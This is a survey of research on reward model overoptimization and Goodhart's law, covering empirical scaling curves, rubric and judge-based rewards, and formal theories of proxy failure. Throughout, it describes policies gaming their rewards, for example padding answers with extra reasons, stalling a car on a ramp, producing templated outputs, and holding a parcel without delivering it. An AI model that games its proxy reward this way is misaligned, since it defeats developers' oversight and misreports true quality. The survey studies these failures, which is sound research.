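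The square root matters because even a perfect proxy gives diminishing returns per nat. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that if true rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At 2 nats the limit is 2 standard deviations, and doubling it to 4 takes 8 nats. The true reward would therefore flatten out on a graph against KL even if the proxy had no errors. A perfect proxy could give a straight line on a graph against d, so a downward bend there is a better sign that the proxy is failing.

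### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n formula expands to R = αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

The true reward is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

As an illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in a best-of-n experiment. The true reward then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach.

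| Answers drawn (n) | KL in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

With best-of-n, drawing 60,000 answers instead of 100 takes 600 times as much compute and gives a slightly worse result. The optimization would not become useless until around 200 billion draws, and cost would normally stop a developer long before the damage became serious.

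Reinforcement learning is more sensitive than best-of-n to the quality of the proxy because the formula for its peak has α/β in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7. Halving β to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises it to 5.0. In the best-of-n formula, halving β only doubles the peak's distance and height.

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying different ones on their data, so a good fit to that data is weaker evidence for them. But they also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it when their data went only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For a proxy like the one in the table, the earlier data would have stopped just short of the peak, so a successful prediction would have included a fall that nobody had yet observed.

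The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small changes to the policy. The team did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score grew roughly in proportion to d at larger distances.

### What raises or lowers the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. The constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and for reinforcement learning the same α worked for every size and only β changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were hardly better than guessing and did not fit the trend.

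More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the true reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues later proposed a rule for the height of the peak. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt. The highest true reward grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) grows so slowly that a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it. The rule fitted far better than one based on M or √M. For the smallest proxies, though, plain ln M fitted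 almost equally well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the true reward. It acted much like stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

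They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the true reward against the proxy score instead of KL. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

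### What α and β may stand for

Gao and colleagues related α and β to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Normally distributed noise makes the true reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall, so they attributed the gap between the proxy's slope and α to the regressional variant. They attributed β mostly to the extremal variant, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones.

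They did not expect the experiment to capture the adversarial variant, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They advised caution in extending the curves to more capable systems, which might not follow the same trend.

This reading is plausible, and β shrank as the reward models grew, which would be expected if larger networks score unfamiliar answers more accurately. But no experiment varied noise and unfamiliarity separately, and the curve alone cannot rule out other causes, such as heavy-tailed noise.

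A gold reward model is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for people. It belonged to the same family of networks as the proxies, so they may have shared some of its errors. An answer that exploited a shared error would have raised both scores, and the experiment would have counted it as a real improvement. The gold model might also have scored some unusual but good answers too low. And the set-up leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want, which was the problem with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

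### When better agents behave worse

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical for both. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization.

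In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks of very different sizes in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand. They also wrote the true reward as a formula, so they could calculate it without a judge. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt.

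In one traffic simulation, a neural network controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks merge, which slows the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size keep the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the stopped car never arrives.

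Larger networks were not always harmful. In Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and earned a higher true reward, measured in points scored. Training longer on another Riverraid proxy, which penalized jerky movement too lightly, first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the experiments with language models.

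Whether the diabetes result counts as a failure depends on the goal. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as low cost for a patient who could not easily pay. A doctor might well have preferred the larger network's treatment.

In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even where optimizing the proxy did harm. Baker's model of incentive pay also implies that relying on a measure's past correlation with the goal is risky. The abrupt changes are harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' smooth curves. A formula fitted to the smaller traffic networks would have given a developer no reason to expect the stopped car.

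The difference may come from how the policies were trained before the experiments began. Pan and colleagues' networks learned all their behaviour from the proxy, so a larger network could find a strategy that a smaller one could not carry out. Gao and colleagues started from language models that already imitated good human answers, and they compared the larger and smaller policies at the same distance from their starting points.

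### Training without a separate reward model

In 2023 a method called direct preference optimization removed the separate reward model. It turns round the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with β again the size of the penalty, to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. They can then train the policy directly on people's choices, in effect using the policy as its own reward model.

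Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods with three model sizes and seven penalty strengths. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to compare the results with human-written summaries. The share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. With weak penalties, performance was best after a quarter of the data. The decline therefore began before the models had seen any example twice, so simple memorization is an unlikely cause.

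Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, did about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the true reward rises and then falls, but poor evidence for either formula in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smallest models overoptimized most, the opposite of the pattern in the traffic simulations. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was much more stable. This is probably because the same network serves as both policy and proxy here, so a larger policy is also a better proxy. The small models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the hump in true reward and may have made it worse.

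### Rubrics as rewards

By 2026 many developers were using rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics look less vulnerable to overoptimization than a single score because each criterion is explicit.

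Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a cheap judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

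Some disagreement between the two judges was inevitable. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a constant bias in one judge could shift its curve up or down, but could not make the stronger judge's score fall while the other's rose. A bias that changed as the answers changed could still produce that pattern, so the researchers also examined the answers and found that they had become repetitive and followed a template late in training.

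In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent and showed no upward trend.

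Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. It might have peaked later, as the formulas would predict for a better proxy, but the run was too short to tell.

The weak judge's errors were ordinary. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or addressed the right topic but missed the specific claim. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, but each type became more common. The policy seems mostly to have learned to trigger mistakes the judge was already making, which is slightly at odds with the idea that optimization does its damage by reaching unfamiliar conditions.

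Problems remained even with a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare the trained policy with the original one, with and without the rubric. The models preferred the trained policy only when they had the rubric, and otherwise preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. This is a version of the mismatch between correct labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues had to leave out.

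### Judges that reason

Stronger judges increasingly write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with ordinary judges followed the familiar pattern, in which training rewards rose while scores from a gold-standard judge fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold-standard judge.

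Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the reverse for creative writing. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories. They trained smaller judges to match it, some that reasoned before naming the better story and some that only named it. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories written by people. But when the judges supplied rewards, those that did not reason produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. In one experiment, a reasoning judge with 79 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82 percent accuracy.

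The disagreement may come from how the judges were trained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, the reasoning judges worked well only when they learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their judges only for correct verdicts, so nothing kept the reasoning sound once the stories began to change. They offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a judge will work as a training target.

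In their experiments, larger policies also began to decline sooner. With the same reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130, although the 8-billion policy also reached the highest peak. This looks more like Pan and colleagues' result than Gao and colleagues'. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same growth in false credit with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments the size of the decline followed no steady trend from 1.7 to 8 billion. There seems to be no general rule that larger policies overoptimize sooner.

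Using a model as the gold judge weakens all these experiments. In one of Raychev and colleagues' best-scoring runs, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line. A human who read a few dozen of them would probably rate them lower than the gold judge did. When a different model compared the best stories produced with each kind of judge, the winning side won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion

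*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids a model judge by using a task with a computable answer. A set of rules decides whether to authorize a request in each of 124,416 possible situations, and a program can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. A policy has to give reasons for the decision. One proxy checks whether those reasons are sufficient, and the policy learned to satisfy it by padding its answers with extra reasons. The proxy score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The fall is modest and was measured on only 96 test cases, but errors by a model judge can't explain it.

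The true reward does not always rise first. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. The proxy score climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7 percent. The model's responses grew to the length limit, and about nine in ten lacked the final line, where the answer belonged. In Baker's terms, the proxy was nearly at a right angle to the goal, so light optimization could do little to raise the true reward.

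This experiment also shows how much a curve depends on how one scores the goal. During training, Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and by that measure the true reward stayed flat. The final test implies that the average fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.04 after it, because most of the lost answers had been little better than guesses. A lawyer who needs an answer would judge the change by the drop from 50 to 7 percent.

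Human judgements remain scarce. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used texts that several people had already rated, including summaries, translations and stories. They did not train a policy for the main tests. They gave more weight to the texts that a proxy scored highly and calculated how average human-rated quality changed. For small changes they proved that the gain is approximately

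A√KL + B × KL

In terms of d this is Ad + Bd², which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with A as α and −B as β. Gao and colleagues had found the shape by trial and error, while here it follows from the mathematics of reweighting. The proof also gives the first constant a clear meaning:

A = √2 × (correlation between proxy and human quality) × (standard deviation of human quality)

If this carries over to the earlier example, α = 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, which is the correlation when the goal and the proxy's noise have equal variances. This supports the view that α reflects ordinary noise in the proxy.

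The formula predicted the gain on Choi and colleagues' held-out texts better than simpler rules did. But they tested it only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers reaches about 0.19 nats. A negative B shows that the gain is beginning to level off, but not that it will later become a loss. When they trained a policy, the improvement was about half of what the idealized reweighting gave. Of these experiments, only the one by Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the whole rise and fall.

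### The old claims against the curves

These experiments largely support Goodhart's claim that control weakens the link between an indicator and its goal, though the size of the effect varies greatly. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, for example, stayed close to the independent checkers throughout training. The experiments give less support to Strathern's version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A reward model is a target from the first step of training, yet in most of these experiments it remained a useful measure for a good while afterwards.

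The proxy generally overstates the true reward by more as optimization increases, which fits Campbell's "the more ... the more". But his wording is wrong about the true reward itself, which often rises at first and falls only when optimization continues past a peak. The studies of schools and hospitals could not locate that peak.

The best-of-n curves also confirm that a proxy can fail without anyone responding to it, since the policy generates every answer before the reward model scores any of them. These experiments do not test Campbell's claim that independent checks reduce the damage, because the gold judges were used only for measurement, not for training.

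The formulas also give the point at which there is too much pressure, which Goodhart and Campbell left open. But they do so only after someone has measured the true reward and fitted α and β for a particular proxy, policy and method. A developer who can get gold judgements for a small experiment can use the formulas to forecast the results of a larger one. They are less useful for a new task where nobody can score the goal, and a sudden change like the one on the highway ramp could make the forecast wrong.

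## 2020–2026: When more optimization helps, stalls or does harm

The measured curves show the peak of the true reward for particular proxies, but they do not explain why there has to be a peak or whether a different proxy would have let the true reward keep rising. From 2020, theorists replaced the old claim that a proxy collapses under pressure with conditions under which optimization helps, stalls or does harm. The conditions differ because the theorists considered different flaws in the proxy. A proxy can omit part of the goal, weigh the parts wrongly, or contain an error that is nearly always small but occasionally enormous.

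### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. It keeps raising the attributes in its objective for as long as it can, even when this lowers the others. The robot is much like the teacher whose bonus depends on a test of basic skills, except that the teacher enjoys some of the untested work.

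Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement have reached their maximum of about 7.07 each and the other two have fallen to 0. The early shifts raised the total because revenue and engagement were scarce. The proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly, so the later fall comes entirely from its omission of diversity and well-being.

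Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which here means bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough.

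The compactness condition is plausible wherever people value each extra unit of something less as they get more of it. It fails if gaining a unit of revenue always means losing exactly one unit of well-being and the person values them equally, because the robot can then trade one for the other forever without changing the total. The condition on the omitted attribute is more restrictive. In the website example, no attribute can go below zero, and the designer ends up at 14.1 instead of 16, which is a modest loss. "Arbitrarily bad" outcomes require an omitted attribute that can fall very low, such as people's safety.

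The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed while the robot optimizes indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that harm is no longer guaranteed if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if the person can revise the objective often enough and the robot wastes nothing.

### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe

A designer might hope to find a simplified proxy that is never harmful to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of what that would take. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The true reward and the proxy are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

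J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

If no such pair exists, an improvement on the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it sometimes scores two choices equally when one is better but never ranks the worse one higher.

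That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0.4, while the owner would score them 0.5 and 1.4. Random policies let the robot trade an arbitrarily small amount of what the proxy measures for a large amount of what it doesn't, so any difference between proxy and goal eventually produces a reversal like this one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all random policies are available, the only unhackable proxies either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or treat every policy as equally good. Considering only policies that nearly maximize the proxy doesn't help. If only a finite number of policies are available, a safe but imperfect proxy always exists.

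Language models choose their words at random, so in practice every useful reward model is hackable in this sense. The experiments with summaries suggest that the definition is too broad to guide practice well, since labelers judged that light optimization against a hackable reward model improved the results. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never reach. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes could in principle solve climate change instead and earn nothing, but that is no reason to expect problems when training it to wash dishes.

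Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what developers care about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy then earns a lower true reward than the base policy did. This definition is stricter than that of overoptimization, because a model that has passed its peak true reward but is still better than the base policy is overoptimized but not reward hacking.

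### A change of direction at the boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Any reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward are each a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. The achievable frequencies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

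Training starts with a policy inside the solid and moves it roughly in the direction of the proxy. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the policy reaches a face, it cannot continue straight, so it follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true goal.

A cleaning robot with three hours to spend gives a small example. It takes one hour to polish a table and two to wash a floor. The proxy awards one point for each, but the owner cares only about floors, so the angle is 45 degrees. The robot begins by doing more of both equally, until it polishes one table and washes one floor. All three hours are now in use. The only way to raise the proxy is to give up the floor for two more tables:

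| | Tables | Floors | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The proxy gains much less for each unit of movement along the face than it did before. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

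(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the example, the proxy's direction has length √2, so with θ = 45 degrees the right-hand side is 1. Before the robot runs out of time, it gains 1.41 points per unit of distance. Afterwards it gains 1 point over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit. This is below 1, so a developer following the rule stops just in time. A developer who believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.25 and carry on until the robot washed no floors.

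Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds, mostly grids, random networks of states and branching trees. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. The loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could begin to fall.

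The 19.3 percent figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail, since designers do not choose rewards at random. The rule requires the developer to have a trustworthy limit on the angle. It is also hard to use on a language model, which encounters far too many situations for anyone to list their frequencies. The explanation is more useful than the rule. It accounts for abrupt failures as well as gradual ones, because a slightly different proxy can have its maximum at an entirely different corner.

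*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a tiny error in the proxy is enough to stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and then waits 1,000 steps for the next one, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If the proxy also gives one point for each step spent holding a parcel, as encouragement, the robot scores highest by picking one up and never delivering it.

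### How large the error can get

Another line of work returns to Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator, who keeps every candidate whose proxy value is above a threshold. The proxy value is the goal's value plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, raising the threshold keeps improving the expected value of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examined other kinds of error.

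The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. To pass a threshold of 6, a good candidate, whose goal value is 1, needs an error above 5, while a poor one, whose goal value is 0, needs an error above 6. If an error above 5 is much more common than one above 6, the candidates that pass will be mostly good. The following table gives the good candidate's chance of passing divided by the poor candidate's, for three kinds of error that are independent of the goal.

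| Threshold | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In the last column, the chance of an error above x is 1/x^2.5 for x of 1 or more. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. An error of 11 is nearly as likely as one of 10, so a very high score is evidence of almost nothing except a large error.

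El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved corresponding results for whole populations of candidates, measuring the correlation between proxy and goal among those that pass selection. When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches zero at some threshold, beyond which stricter selection leaves the average goal value unchanged. They call this weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative among the top candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value rises, then drops sharply and returns to what it was with no selection. They call this strong Goodhart.

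From the power-law case they derived a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

√(ρ⁻² − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 this is √(1.2346 − 1) = 0.484, or 48 percent, although the paper prints 49. For ρ = 0.99 it is 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this standard, almost no real measure is good enough for almost any real use. A university that admits one applicant in ten would need an admissions test with a correlation of about 0.995 with the quality it wants to select for.

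The rule assumes that the error is independent of the goal and follows a power law, and that the goal has a maximum. The theorem behind it also describes the limit in which the error is very small compared with the goal, and the rule drops a constant factor from the theorem, so the percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. If the error is instead normally distributed and ρ = 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the proxy remains a good guide to the goal until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion.

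The distribution of the goal matters as much as that of the error. If the goal also follows a power law, a few exceptional candidates can have enough merit to match the largest errors. When the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates tends to 1, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the error had the heavier tail, but harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in 4 million, instead of the one in 256 that the rule gives. The value of scientific papers or business ideas might follow a power law, since a few are worth vastly more than the rest. A multiple-choice exam looks more like the case with a maximum, since nobody can score above 100 percent.

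### A worked example with one bad candidate in 1,000

The goal's value can rise and then fall with more optimization even if the proxy's error doesn't follow a power law. Suppose the goal has a standard normal distribution and the proxy measures it exactly, except for a random 1 in 1,000 candidates, for which the proxy is too high by 10. A developer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy value.

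If none of the n candidates has the error, the developer gets the best one. If exactly one has it, the developer gets that candidate, because ordinary values never come close to 10. Its expected goal value is zero, because the error occurs at random. If several have it, the developer gets the best of those.

| n | Chance that no candidate has the error | Average goal of the best candidate | Expected goal of the winner |
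|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.24 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 4.38 | 2.5 |

For n = 100, the main term is 0.905 × 2.51 = 2.27. For n = 1,000, it is 0.368 × 3.24 = 1.19, and draws with two or more errors add about 0.18, for a total of 1.37. Going from 10 candidates to 100 improves the best candidate a lot and rarely introduces an error. Going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.73 and raises the chance of at least one error from under 10 percent to 63 percent. The expected goal is lowest, at about 0.9, when n is around 2,500.

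After that, the expected goal rises again. With 10,000 candidates, about ten have the error, and all ten get the same 10 extra points, so the developer is in effect choosing the best of ten. The recovery depends on the error having a fixed size. If the error could be 10, 100 or 1,000, with slowly decreasing probability, the developer would keep choosing the candidate with the largest error, and the expected goal would gradually return to zero and stay there.

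The correlation between proxy and goal in this example is 0.95, which would satisfy most people who check a measure before using it. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule, a developer would keep at least 32 percent of candidates, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of three. The expected goal would then be only about 0.84, compared with 2.3 for the best of 100. Their rule doesn't strictly apply here because this goal has no maximum and this error does, but a developer would rarely know that beforehand.

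The example also makes Gao and colleagues' curves harder to interpret. They attributed the downturn mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In this example, performance on the true goal still rises and then falls, even though every candidate comes from the same distribution and the error is pure noise.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model contains errors, what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on the tail of the error distribution. The selection results depend on the same property.

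If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the penalty works as intended. The best policy under the penalty achieves a higher expected goal value than the starting model, and that value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. The penalty also limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain while staying close to the starting model.

Heavy tails remove that limit. Suppose that the chance of the starting model writing an answer that scores above s is 1/s³. An answer above 1,000 then turns up once in a billion. Now change the policy so that it writes such an answer once in 100 times and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy score rises by at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The KL divergence is

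0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

which is less than the 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two answers. Aiming higher makes it cheaper still. If the policy writes an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is still at least 10 and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The reward grows in proportion to s, but the cost depends on the logarithm of how rare the answer was. For a standard normal error, an answer above 1,000 is so rare that the same trick would cost about 5,000 nats.

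Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward can be arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily close to zero while the true goal is no better served than before, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 have not changed. "Catastrophic" may be too strong for a model that has only failed to improve, although the theorem allows the remaining answer to be very bad. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. They thought a real policy was more likely to drift a long way from the starting model, in which case its true reward could still improve.

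"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from the larger model. Using the best sequence found in 1 percent of answers would have increased the KL divergence from the original language model by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

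This result is reassuring, but it covers only two models, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also describes the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true goal. A light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error. Heavy tails are not a concern when the reward comes from a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because the error cannot exceed 1.

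### Errors that depend on the goal

The theorem with independent errors predicts no overoptimization if reward models have light tails, but Gao and colleagues measured a lot of it. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. A reward model's mistakes are probably more common in some kinds of answer than in others, and the features that make it overrate an answer most may also make that answer bad. They also mention that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

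They give an example in which stricter selection can lower the average goal even though the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of the goal. The goal has a standard normal distribution. Ordinary candidates, whose goal lies between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all the others have no error. The average goal is 0.74 among candidates with a proxy value above 1, but only 0.34 among those above 3, because most of the latter are ordinary candidates with large positive errors, and excellent candidates are rarer. However strict the selection becomes, the average goal never exceeds about 1. A reward model that scores clearly good and clearly bad answers reliably, but not the rest, would have an error of this shape.

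El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when a proxy's error depends on the goal, optimizing the proxy can make the expected goal fall without limit. In their worst case, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse, so the highest proxy values come from the worst candidates. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users get used to what they see. The proxy underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best one achieved a true score of 56,539, and the one that the proxy ranked first achieved 986. They present the simulation as suggestive, which seems right, since they chose how much the proxy underestimated the effect.

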